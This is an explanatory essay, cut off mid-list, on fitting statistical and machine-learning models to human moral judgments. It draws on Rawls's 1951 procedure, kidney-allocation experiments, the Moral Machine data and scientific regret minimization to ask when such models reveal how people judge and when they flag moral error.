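# Models of human moral judgment as a check on moral error and as evidence of how people judge

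## Moral judgments as data, and four meanings of moral error

A moral judgment is a person's verdict that an act or choice is right, wrong, permitted or better than another. Researchers can treat these verdicts as data by collecting thousands of them, looking for the considerations behind them, and writing a formula or computer program that gives the same verdicts. Some of the psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists who do this want to know how people judge. Others hope to catch mistakes, such as a verdict that someone gave while tired or ill-informed and would take back once rested or better informed.

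*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) reports a kidney transplant surgeon's account of a night when both concerns applied. Someone woke him at 3 a.m. to tell him that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. The kidney would not stay viable for long, so he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get it. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

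The surgeon was a real person, and his choice of, say, patient A over patient B is easy to record. It may also be possible to predict, though the program for doing so was only a proposal. Suppose the program had learned how he chooses from several hundred choices he made earlier, at his desk, between pairs of made-up patients. If it predicts that he will choose B tonight, then on Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's view he has a reason to stop, think again, and perhaps ask an ethics committee if there is time.

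A program like this is a fitted model, meaning a formula or program with settings chosen to reproduce a set of recorded judgments. In a simple version, the researchers describe each patient by a handful of features, such as age, years on the waiting list and drinking history. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how far the feature moves the choice. A computer adjusts the weights until the model's choices agree with the surgeon's as often as possible. The researchers then check the model on choices they held back, since agreement with the choices used for fitting proves little.

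Models of moral judgment don't need hand-picked features. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi, a program that takes in situations written in ordinary English. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments, and its answers matched those of the human participants on 92.8% of the examples it had not seen. It outputs "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

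### Describing a judgment and endorsing it

A fitted model supports a descriptive claim, which is about what people judge and why. A normative claim is about what is right, or what people ought to judge. The two are easy to confuse, partly because a descriptive claim can contain the word "should". In preliminary surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney. This result describes the participants, and a different sample might have answered differently. However many people agree, their agreement doesn't establish the normative claim that wealth should not influence who gets a kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the same point about their own surveys, and Jiang and colleagues released their collection of judgments without endorsing them as correct.

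In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) imagine an outbreak in which hospitals run short of beds and ventilators, and clinicians ration them under rules that leave room for discretion. A model fitted to the clinicians' decisions may reveal that a feature no written rule mentions affects who gets a bed. The feature could be a sound criterion that nobody had written down, or it could be a bias. Its weight in the model would be the same either way, and Awad and colleagues leave it to ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, to decide which it is.

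### Rawls's procedure of 1951

Starting from people's judgments and working back to principles that reproduce them is an older idea than any of these programs. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people whose interests conflict. He proposed to begin with the judgments of trustworthy people in trustworthy conditions, then look for principles that fit those judgments.

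The people he called competent moral judges have normal intelligence (he doubted that more was necessary). They know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, as well as the facts of the case. They are reasonable, meaning that they follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to change their minds, and know their own prejudices well enough to allow for them. They can also imagine having other people's interests, and they give each of those interests the care they would give their own.

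Rawls deliberately left the judge's conclusions off this list. If competent judges seem to apply a principle intuitively, he wanted that to count in the principle's favor. The argument would be circular if accepting the principle were what made someone competent. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, still finds the outcome more doctrinaire than the design should have allowed.

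A competent judge can still have a bad night, so Rawls filtered the judgments as well as the people. He called a judgment considered if it meets seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally.
3. The conflict of interests is real, and preferably of an ordinary kind. Hypothetical cases are out.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
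5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle. (The threat of a circle again: a principle cannot get honest support from verdicts that it produced.)

The surgeon's choice at 3 a.m. fails the fourth condition. More awkwardly, the choices he made at his desk fail the third, as do nearly all the other data researchers use to fit models. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases because he wanted people to judge problems they knew and had had the chance to reflect on. A transplant surgeon comparing two imaginary patients arguably satisfies that aim, but a member of the public clicking through pairs of patients on a website does so less well.

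Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as Rawls's procedure carried out at scale, which overstates the similarity. The judgments they use come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States responding to written descriptions of situations, whereas Rawls wanted selected judges and real disputes. Both projects do work from many cases up to a general pattern.

The next step after collecting the judgments is explication. A set of principles explicates a group of considered judgments if any competent person who applied the principles intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdict on each. One of Rawls's principles ranks competing claims to a good by the needs and wants that the good can satisfy. A claim to a share of food, for example, is ranked by the claimant's need for food, not by the number of letters in their surname. The principles must be in ordinary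 language, and there must be few of them, because a separate principle for every case would fit the judgments perfectly but teach us nothing. The only evidence against an explication is a considered judgment that the principles fail to yield or that they contradict.

This sounds much like fitting a model, and Rawls did call explication an empirical inquiry, but he denied that it was a theory of what causes the judgments. The judges may have reached their verdicts through intuition, emotion or upbringing. The principles explicate the verdicts as long as applying them would give the same results. A good fit therefore doesn't show how the person reached the verdict, and the same is true of the surgeon's program.

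Rawls did not think fit alone was enough to justify a principle. He set four tests for justification, and the last concerns error. Sometimes a principle conflicts with a considered judgment and people, on reflection, give up the judgment. For example, competent people often condemn someone for a character trait he could not have changed even if he had chosen to, but they frequently withdraw the blame when shown that it breaks a rule they accept. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to find out what had caused the mistake, such as a false belief about a fact or a narrow bias. His method therefore included a check on moral error from the start. He later wrote of reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments of cases until they agree. The 1951 account does not use this term, and Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium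 and Its Original Function*, warns that it differs from the later account in other ways too.

### The comparison with grammar

In 1951 Rawls compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice*, he compared ethics with grammar, and the legal scholar Mikhail later wrote a book about that comparison.

English speakers can tell at once that "the cat sat mat the on" is wrong, though most could not state the rule it breaks. Linguists call this underlying knowledge competence. They call what a speaker says on a given occasion performance, and it includes slips. For example, a tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence and give a plural subject a singular verb. The rules of his English haven't changed, so a linguist studying those rules discounts the slip. The speaker will usually correct it himself when he hears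 it played back.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg apply this to morality. They hold that a person's moral competence shows in the judgments they would make if they were not misled by ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. A hasty judgment made late at night is an example of performance. Mahlmann (2023) also allows for "performance errors" in a theory of moral cognition.

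The comparison with grammar makes sense of the idea that someone can get his own morality wrong. It also gives researchers a tempting excuse for a model's failed predictions, but if they attribute every failure to performance errors, the model becomes impossible to refute. They therefore need separate evidence of an error, such as that the person lacked a fact, was exhausted, or changed his answer on a second reading. The comparison breaks down for whole societies. A society can agree that slavery is permissible and be wrong, whereas English speakers cannot all be wrong about English grammar, because their usage determines what it is.

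### Four ways to be mistaken

"That judgment was an error" can therefore mean several things. Suppose that the surgeon gives the kidney to patient A. A critic might have any of these complaints in mind:

1. The judgment rests on a false factual belief. The surgeon thinks that A has waited longer than B, and the charts show the reverse.
2. The judgment conflicts with the person's other judgments. Last month the surgeon had a pair of patients who matched these two in every respect he thinks important, and he chose the one in B's position.
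3. A feature that the person rejects moved the judgment. The surgeon chose A because he likes A, and he himself says that liking a patient should count for nothing. His liking is then a rejected feature.
4. The judgment departs from the moral truth, or from the correct moral theory. The surgeon has his facts right, he is consistent, and he stands by his reason, which is that A is younger. But suppose that youth in fact gives nobody a stronger claim to a kidney. Then he chose wrongly.

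Someone can easily check whether the surgeon's choice rests on a false belief by reading him the charts and asking him again. If he corrects the belief but makes the same choice, the choice didn't rest on it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would test this by experiment, giving participants different amounts of information and seeing whose judgments change. Some beliefs can't be checked this way. Rawls discusses the Inquisition, which justified itself by claiming that the teaching of heretics increased the number of the damned. He objected that no acceptable evidence supports this belief, which is a weaker objection than saying it has been shown to be false.

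A researcher can look for a conflict by showing the surgeon both cases together and asking what distinguishes them. If he can name no difference that matters to him, he has to give up at least one of the two choices, although nothing so far indicates which. It is hard to know when two cases really match. Many people count a patient's dependent children in the patient's favor, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note, but they may count the children for less, or for nothing, if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Someone who weighs children differently in those two cases is probably drawing a distinction.

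Researchers need two measurements to tell whether a person's choices depend on a feature he rejects. They ask him which features should play no part, and then they vary one of those features while holding the others fixed. Suppose someone deciding which patients get a kidney says that race should not count. If he chooses white patients more often than black patients who match them in everything else, race is affecting his choices despite what he says. A few hundred decisions might reveal this pattern, which no single decision could show.

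These checks depend on the modest premise that a person should not judge from false beliefs, contradict himself, or let features he rejects sway him. They do not require anyone to settle which moral theory is true. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that most people already accept the premise, including many who deny that there are objective moral truths. People freely cite ignorance and bias when they criticize others' judgments, even if they are slower to apply that standard to their own.

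Many judgments that seem wrong would pass these checks. Suppose a surgeon sincerely believes that rich patients deserve kidneys more than poor ones, knows every patient's chart, and always picks the richer patient. He would pass all of them. Calling him mistaken is a normative claim that needs a moral argument to support it.

Most cases are less lopsided than that one. Most participants in the kidney surveys thought that a patient's history of alcohol abuse should matter. If all that counts is how much good the transplant will do, it is an error to hold past drinking against a patient who would benefit as much as another, but if people must answer for damage they did to themselves, it is an error to ignore the drinking. Even a perfect model of everybody's choices would not help a researcher decide which of these is the error. Scoring judgments against the moral truth requires a list of right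 answers, and moral theories give different ones.

Conversely, a surgeon who picked A out of fondness may have picked the right patient. Discovering the fondness gives him less reason for confidence, but it does not show that B should have had the kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accordingly say that they do not aim to tell people what is really moral. They treat the judgments of an informed, rational and impartial person, the "ideal observer" of an older philosophical theory, as evidence of what is right, but they allow that such a person could be wrong.

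We can ask of every model of this kind what it shows about how people judge and when it gives a reason to distrust a judgment. The surgeon faces both questions if he has chosen patient A and the program predicts B. Perhaps the model has captured how he chooses when he is rested and informed, and tonight he made a mistake. Or perhaps he knew something about patient A that the model's features don't include.

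## Fitting a model to moral choices and finding what it leaves out

When the surgeon picks patient A and his program predicts B, the program may lack a feature that he was right to consider. To search for missing features, researchers first need a formula that predicts choices from features, and many choices to fit it to. Much of this data has come from two tasks, in which people decide which of two patients gets a kidney or which of two groups a driverless car should spare.

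### The kidney task

Participants read short descriptions of two fictional patients and pick the one who should get the only kidney available. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) began with four facts about each patient: decades of life gained from the transplant, number of dependent children, drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of serious crimes committed. A computer chose most of the values at random. Each session had 60 pairs, including two attention checks in which one patient would lose years of life by getting the kidney.

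The exact meaning of a feature matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), for instance, explains *life years gained* to participants as the years of life the transplant adds, so a patient who would live 7 years without the kidney and 15 years with it gains 8. This differs from youth, since a 60-year-old can gain more years than a 30-year-old. If the descriptions gave only ages, a participant who cared about years gained would look just like one who cared about youth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest separating the two by varying life expectancy independently of age.

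Someone also has to decide which features go into the descriptions. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people online to name four things that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The counts were 18 and 5 for dependents, and 9 and 4 for criminal record. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably inflated its count, and more people might have endorsed criminal record if asked about it directly. Freedman and colleagues kept age and two kinds of health problem for their main study. The fitted model therefore could not give any weight to dependents or criminal record, even if participants in that study thought they mattered.

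Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg advise against simply asking people for their weights, because people seem to be better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much they matter. They recommend pairs in which the features favor different choices, since easy pairs reveal very little about the weights. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, a patient who stood to gain 20 years and supported two elderly relatives got 99.2% of the choices over one who stood to gain 5 years and supported nobody. Almost any sensible set of weights would predict that result. A harder pair does more to narrow the range of plausible weights. For example, someone who prefers a patient with two dependents to an otherwise identical patient who has none but would gain five more years has shown, roughly, that two dependents outweigh five years for them.

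Even a short list of features yields more pairs than anyone could judge. The five features in that second study allow 2,880 different patients and over four million pairs. Each participant judges a few hundred pairs, so researchers need a model to predict the participant's answers to the rest.

### The choice rule

The usual model gives each feature one weight and adds up the results. It takes the difference between patients A and B on each feature, multiplies the difference by the feature's weight, and sums:

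log odds of choosing A = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + w₃(A₃ − B₃) + …

Here w₁ is the weight of feature 1, and A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on it. The odds of choosing A are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and the logarithm is natural. A sum of zero means even odds, a positive sum favors A, and a negative sum favors B.

Suppose a participant's weights are 0.1 for each life year gained, 0.4 for each dependent and −0.2 for each daily drink. (These weights are invented.) Patient A would gain 15 years, has no dependents and does not drink. Patient B would gain 10 years, has two dependents and takes two drinks a day.

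| Feature | Invented weight | A | B | Weight × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 0.10 | 15 | 10 | +0.5 |
| Dependents | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Drinks per day | −0.2 | 0 | 2 | +0.4 |
| Sum | | | | +0.1 |

The odds of choosing A are e^0.1, or about 1.105 to 1, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 0.525. This participant is only slightly more likely to choose A than B. If B had a third dependent, the sum would fall to −0.3 and the probability of choosing A to 0.43. The weights also imply that one dependent counts as much as four life years or two daily drinks.

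Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices. A computer tries many sets of weights and keeps the set that makes those choices most probable. Statisticians call this model logistic regression.

Freedman and colleagues used the closely related Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score and takes the probability of choosing A to be A's score divided by the sum of both scores. (If a patient's score is e raised to the weighted sum of the patient's features, this is the same rule as before.) They illustrate it with three patients and 100 votes on each pair. Patient *a* beats *b* 63 times, *a* beats *c* 72 times, and *b* beats *c* 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 wins. The predictions are slightly off because only the ratios between scores matter, so the model has two free numbers to fit three results. Any model simpler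 than its data will make some errors, which are mainly of interest if they have a pattern.

A feature's weight or score measures how reliably it tips the choice, not how important it is. In Freedman and colleagues' main study, 289 people each judged all 28 pairs that can be made from eight patients. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.236. These scores imply that about four people in five would pick the healthy patient but, as Freedman and colleagues point out, not that saving him is over four times as important. They also used the scores to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, a scheme in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order gave nearly the same matches.

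Forced choices make this problem worse. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes two patients who are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A model fitted to the forced choices would give a large weight to one extra drink a week, though most of these people don't think it should decide who gets a kidney.

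Coin flips also don't simply stand in for ties. In a pilot study with 15 pairs of patients, McElfresh and colleagues let one group choose a patient or flip a coin, and required another group to choose. The group that had to choose gave the less popular patient 17% of its votes. In the other group, 30% of answers were coin flips. Excluding those gives the less popular patient 11% of the remaining votes, and splitting them evenly gives that patient 23%, so neither method reproduces the 17%.

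### Testing a model, and why a perfect one still misses

A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any set of choices, including the chance variation in them. McElfresh and colleagues gave each participant in their main study 40 pairs, fitted models to 20 of the answers, and tested the models on the other 20. One model was a small neural network, which builds its own combinations of features and has far more adjustable numbers than a simple weighted sum.

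For participants who could flip a coin, the network typically gave a probability of about 96% to the answers it had trained on. On the new answers the figure was about 32%, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the three options. The network had memorized the first 20 answers. A simple model, with three weights and one extra number for how small a difference leads the person to flip a coin, went from 44% to 43%. (When participants had to pick a patient, the network did about as well on new answers as the better simple models.)

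Even a perfect model would fail to predict some choices. If a model had exactly the right weights for the participant with the invented weights, its best prediction for the pair above would be A, and it would be wrong 47.5% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues confirmed that people do change their answers when they see the same pair again.

Disagreement among people also limits how accurately a model can predict a whole population's choices. If 70% of people would save the group on the left and 30% the group on the right, a model given only the dilemma can be right at most 70% of the time, by predicting "left" for everyone. The other 30% may have firm views that differ from the majority's, rather than being confused or careless, and a model that was also given information about who was answering could predict some of their choices. Researchers therefore need to estimate the highest achievable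 accuracy to know whether 70% is poor or the best anyone could do.

### The Moral Machine

Twenty answers from one person are too few to support a complicated model, but researchers can pool the answers of many people. Edmond Awad and others used an online game called Moral Machine to gather about forty million decisions from people in over two hundred countries. In each dilemma a driverless car is about to kill someone, and the player decides whether it stays in its lane or swerves. Some dilemmas are a choice between passengers and pedestrians, while in others the car is empty and there are pedestrians in both paths. Players' answers differed from country to country.

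The game has twenty types of character, including a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. The pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally, or there may be no crossing signal. These details combine into millions of dilemmas. The designers also built in several contrasts that they didn't tell players about, such as old against young, fat against fit, and more lives against fewer.

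Researchers usually choose a model's features by keeping the ones that are statistically significant. This doesn't work with a dataset this large, because larger samples make smaller effects significant, and with millions of choices even features with trivial effects are significant. Researchers also don't know in advance which combinations of characters and circumstances to test, and there are more than 11,000 three-way combinations alone.

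### Scientific Regret Minimization

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) propose another way to find the missing features. They first train a neural network to estimate how much of people's behavior is predictable. Then they fit a simple model that a person can read, look for the dilemmas where its predictions differ most from the network's, work out what those dilemmas have in common, and add that to the simple model as a feature. They repeat this until the simple model predicts about as well as the network. "Regret" refers to errors that the simple model could have avoided.

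They tried it on 15.2 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians, fitting each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and testing it on the rest. Their first model gives each type of character a value, adds up the values on each side, and applies the same choice rule as in the kidney example. They call it utilitarian because only the lives saved and lost count. Its accuracy was 0.719. Another model ignores the characters and has just two rules, a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for pedestrians crossing illegally. They call these rules deontological, the philosophers' term for duties that do not depend on consequences alone. A hybrid of both models, with 22 weights, reached an accuracy of 0.756.

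The network used the same information and had over three thousand adjustable parameters. It did worse than the simple models on small samples but overtook them on large ones, reaching 0.768, so the hybrid was missing a regular pattern in people's choices. Nobody can identify that pattern by reading the network's parameters.

An obvious next step would be to list the dilemmas where the hybrid's prediction is farthest from what people chose. Agrawal and colleagues explain why this goes wrong. Let *f(x)* be the true tendency to choose one side in dilemma *x*, *g(x)* the simple model's prediction, and *y* what the researchers actually record, which is *f(x)* plus random error with variance σ². Then, on average over dilemmas,

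E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + σ²

The left side is the error researchers observe. The first term on the right is true misfit, which a better model could remove, and σ² is noise, which no model can remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true share choosing "left" is 0.6, the model predicts 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and four-fifths of it is noise. Selecting the largest errors makes it even harder to separate misfit from noise, because across many thousands of dilemmas those errors are likely to be the ones where the noise was most extreme.

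The hybrid's largest error on the Moral Machine data shows the danger of taking the data at face value and looking for a feature to explain each error. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and on the other side are a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of the 649 people who faced this dilemma chose to kill the humans. The hybrid had predicted 11.5%. Agrawal and colleagues looked up 44 similar dilemmas, and in every one between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. The network predicted 16.8% for the original dilemma.

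Ordinary chance can't explain the odd result, though Agrawal and colleagues attributed it to noise. If about 17% of people would kill the humans, the share in a sample of 649 should almost always be within five percentage points of that. There was probably a recording error, or perhaps one user or a script submitted the same answer hundreds of times. Either way, the data for this dilemma were a worse guide to how people judge than the network's prediction, which drew on people's choices in thousands of other dilemmas.

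Comparing the hybrid with the network produced a more sensible list, topped by dilemmas in which the car must either stay in its lane and kill a human crossing illegally or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier conference paper, gives an example from a smaller portion of the data, using a close forerunner of the hybrid. A pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. The simple model predicted that 41% of players would save the woman. The network predicted 80%, and 78% did. The simple model had added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Both penalties apparently mattered less to most players when the choice was between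 a human and an animal.

So Agrawal and colleagues added a feature for whether a dilemma sets humans against animals. The next cluster of errors led them to consider one for old against young. Both contrasts were among six the game's designers had built in, and the researchers added all six. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and combinations of a contrast with the car's direction and the crossing signal.

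| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 0.630 |
| Character values only | 0.719 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 |
| Hybrid plus six contrasts | 0.760 |
| Plus finer contrasts | 0.764 |
| Plus two-way combinations | 0.764 |
| Plus three-way combinations (final model) | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Ceiling (majority choice in each dilemma) | 0.804 |

The ceiling of 0.804 comes from predicting that everyone makes the most common choice in each dilemma. Agrawal and colleagues computed it on the same choices they used to find the most common one, but they tested the other models on new dilemmas, so the ceiling is somewhat too high. For example, if only one person answered a dilemma, the prediction is always right. The room for improvement above 0.768 is therefore probably smaller than the 3.6 points in the table.

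Accuracy rose by only 1.2 points from the hybrid to the final model, so the dilemmas that the hybrid got badly wrong must have been a small part of the whole. The improvement was modest, but finding the right features was harder than it may seem. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a standard automatic method, which started with 1,562 features, including two- and three-way combinations, and discarded those whose weights it could not distinguish from zero. It kept 181 features and reached an accuracy of 0.758, which was lower than the accuracy of the hybrid with six well-chosen contrasts added. No three-way combination can express "humans against animals", because that contrast depends on everyone on both sides.

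### Limits of the method

The comparison with the network helps only if the network is close enough to the truth. On average, the squared difference between the two models' predictions is the sum of the simple model's true misfit, the network's own squared error, and a term for how correlated their errors are. The last two must add up to less than the noise σ². Nobody can check this directly, because the true tendencies are unknown. As a rough sign, Agrawal and colleagues used the fact that the network had begun to predict better than the simple model.

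The method also can't find mistakes that the network and the simple model share, because their predictions agree and the dilemma never appears on the list. Both models use only the data that the game records. A player might always save the group on the left because of where her mouse is, or imagine that the old man is a grandfather, and neither model can represent these reasons.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the final model as entirely interpretable. It is easier to read than the network, but it has roughly two hundred overlapping weights. The weight for a dog is 0.333 and the weight for an old woman is 0.264, but a separate weight of 1.034 favors humans whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals, so the dog's higher weight doesn't mean that players would sooner save it. Further weights adjust the preference for humans according to the signal and the car's direction. A reader has to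 add up a dozen or so weights to know which way a character counts, whereas each weight in the kidney example could be read alone as a rate of exchange.

### Three experiments on the new features

Some patterns found by searching millions of choices will be accidental. Agrawal and colleagues therefore picked three patterns from the later rounds, wrote down their predictions, and then tested them on 2,086 new participants.

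The first pattern was that the feature for humans against animals, which had improved the model overall, made it err when the human was a criminal. This suggested that players did not extend their usual preference for humans to criminals. In the new experiment, people chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than the other men in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. For example, when the human was crossing legally in the car's path, 65% saved the criminal and 88% saved the homeless man.

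Agrawal and colleagues call this dehumanization. The experiment clearly shows that people save criminals less often, but a model that gave criminals a lower value than other people, without treating them as less human, would predict the same result. Agrawal and colleagues reply that their model already includes a low value for criminals and that the extra feature was still needed. Their argument depends on the assumption that values add up.

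The result for children who cross illegally was more mixed. If the choice is between a girl and an old woman, adding the same adult to both sides should change nothing in an additive model, because the two adults cancel out. In the Moral Machine data, the addition changed players' choices only when the girl's side was crossing illegally. Players seemed to excuse a child on her own but to blame the group for the crossing once it included an adult. Agrawal and colleagues predicted a difference in the four comparisons with illegal crossing and none in the other eight. They found a difference in three of the four and in one of the eight.

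This is weaker support than ten correct predictions out of twelve would suggest. The percentages in the experiment's supplementary table also show the opposite effect from the one described in the written account. In the table as printed, the adult's presence made people more willing to save the young side, though the column headings may have been swapped.

When there was no crossing signal, the benefit of the doubt people gave a pedestrian depended on who the pedestrian was. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, whom players tend to favor, people treated that person as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser. They gave a man or a large person less benefit of the doubt. With an ordinary man in the car's path and a woman on the other side, 14% of people saved him when there was no signal, against an average of 25% for the legal and illegal cases. All eight predictions in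 this experiment were correct. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people who want to save the woman persuade themselves that the man was probably at fault. The pattern is well supported, but this explanation remains a guess because the experiment did not ask participants what they believed about the signal.

### What additive weights assume

The child and the adult on the crossing were a problem for additive weights, and kidney choices raise similar problems. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who want to build models of this kind, ridicule the idea of subtracting four kilograms of fault from five kilograms of dependents and giving the kidney to whoever has a kilogram left over.

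An additive model assumes that each unit of a feature counts the same, so going from no dependents to one changes the log odds as much as going from three to four. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, report that some people consider only whether a patient has any dependents. Suppose such a person gives 0.8 to any patient with dependents, regardless of how many. For the pair in the worked example, this rule gives the same probability of choosing A as the additive model, 0.525. If B has four dependents instead of two, the additive model's probability drops to 0.33, while this person's stays at 0.525. Researchers who had shown people only patients with either zero or two dependents could not tell the two rules apart.

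The model also assumes that a feature counts the same whatever else is true of the patient. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt this. A short time on the waiting list may count less against a patient who needs a kidney as urgently as people who were diagnosed earlier because they had better doctors. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), many participants counted dependents in a patient's favor, but some gave priority to those with young dependents, and one objected that having dependents doesn't mean a patient will take care of the kidney. A single weight per dependent summarizes these participants' views poorly as a group, and perhaps individually too.

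Finally, the model lets enough of one feature outweigh any amount of another. Cousins and colleagues describe people who count how many features favor each patient instead of trading features off. In the worked example, life years and drinks favor A and dependents favor B, so A gets the kidney by two to one. If A would gain only 11 years instead of 15, the count is still two to one, but the additive model switches to B.

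Researchers can relax these assumptions and still have readable models. Cousins and colleagues use models that first transform each feature and then combine the results. A model might turn the number of dependents into a yes or no, for instance, or give less value to each further life year. How it transforms one feature may depend on the value of another. Logistic regression is a special case of this scheme, and on kidney choices their models predicted as well as earlier ones or better. The extra freedom also lets more rules fit the same choices, so researchers need more choices, or better-chosen ones, to decide between the rules.

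### Bias or principle

Agrawal and colleagues label every new contrast they add to their model a "deontological principle". The term fits saving humans before animals, which many people would defend as a principle, but the list also includes sex and body size. In the final model, the weight is −0.402 for old against young, −0.373 for male against female, and −0.293 for fat against fit. As with the clinicians who ration hospital beds, the weights don't show which of these preferences are principles and which are prejudices.

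Three players may all choose to save the athlete for different reasons, and their choices don't show which reason each had. One may save her because he expects her to live longer, and would think it wrong to count her weight for its own sake. Another may save her because he dislikes fat people, and a third may have the same dislike without knowing it.

Researchers who leave contested features out of the descriptions avoid building a prejudice into the model, but they also can't detect one. Freedman and colleagues compared patients only on features their participants found acceptable, and most participants did not accept race. Their data can't show whether the same people would have favored white patients. The Moral Machine included sex, body size and social status, so its data could show that players respond to them.

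The disagreement about criminals would remain even if every player could explain his choice perfectly. "Dehumanization" sounds like a fault, and some players might be ashamed to learn that they had treated a criminal's life as worth little more than a dog's. Others would say that they meant to count serious crimes against a person, because committing them weakens his claim to be saved.

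## From predicting judgments to identifying the mental steps behind them

A model can predict that three Moral Machine players will all save the athlete without identifying how any of them decided. We need to know how they decided to check whether rejected features influenced their judgments. We also need to know this to predict their judgments in new cases, because people who agree on one case for different reasons may disagree on the next.

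The vision scientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. His example was a cash register, which computes a sum. It can do so in decimal or binary, and an engineer can build either version from gears or transistors. We can learn almost nothing about the notation or the parts from seeing that the total on the receipt is right.

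In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues take Marr's work as a model for research on morality. They want theories exact enough to turn a described case into a definite verdict, and they call any such theory an algorithm, including a program that a computer has learned from data. By this definition, a program that predicts a surgeon's choices is an algorithm for those choices, even though the surgeon may use a different one.

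### Two procedures that agree until they don't

Suppose Ruth and Omar each choose between kidney patients. Ruth first compares how many life years each patient would gain. If the difference is at least five years, she picks the patient who would gain more. Otherwise she picks the one with more dependents, or, if they have the same number, the one who would gain more life years. Omar gives each patient 1 point per life year gained and 4.5 points per dependent, then picks the patient with the higher total.

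If life years come in whole numbers and the patients never differ by more than one dependent, Ruth and Omar agree on every pair. For Omar, one dependent outweighs a gap of four years but not five, and Ruth's rule switches at the same point.

| A's extra life years | B's extra dependents | Ruth picks | A's lead in Omar's points | Omar picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | B | −0.5 | B |
| 5 | 1 | A | +0.5 | A |
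| 10 | 2 | A | +1 | A |
| 10 | 3 | A | −3.5 | B |

Both rules would perfectly fit even a million pairs like the top two rows, but a single pair like the bottom row would distinguish them. The row above it can also help distinguish them through response times, although both people pick A. Ruth can stop after reading the life years, so she should answer quickly, while Omar will probably hesitate because his totals are nearly equal.

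Some procedures give the same verdict on every possible pair of patients. Omar could total each patient's points and compare the totals, or he could take the difference on each feature and add up the differences. These are algebraically equivalent, so a researcher couldn't tell which one he uses from his verdicts, however many pairs he judged. The researcher would have to record something else, such as the order in which Omar looks at the numbers.

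### Universalization

Many people feel obliged to vote, although one vote almost never decides a national election and staying home is legal. If someone asks why they don't stay home, they tend to reply, "What if everybody did that?" *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people actually reach some moral judgments by asking this question.

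Taken literally, the question would make it wrong to be a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. Levine and colleagues therefore change it to "What if everyone felt free to do that?" Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and few want to. The procedure then has these steps:

1. Estimate how many people would do the act if they felt morally free to. Levine and colleagues call them interested parties.
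2. Imagine how things would go if all of them did it.
3. Compare this with how things would go if nobody did.
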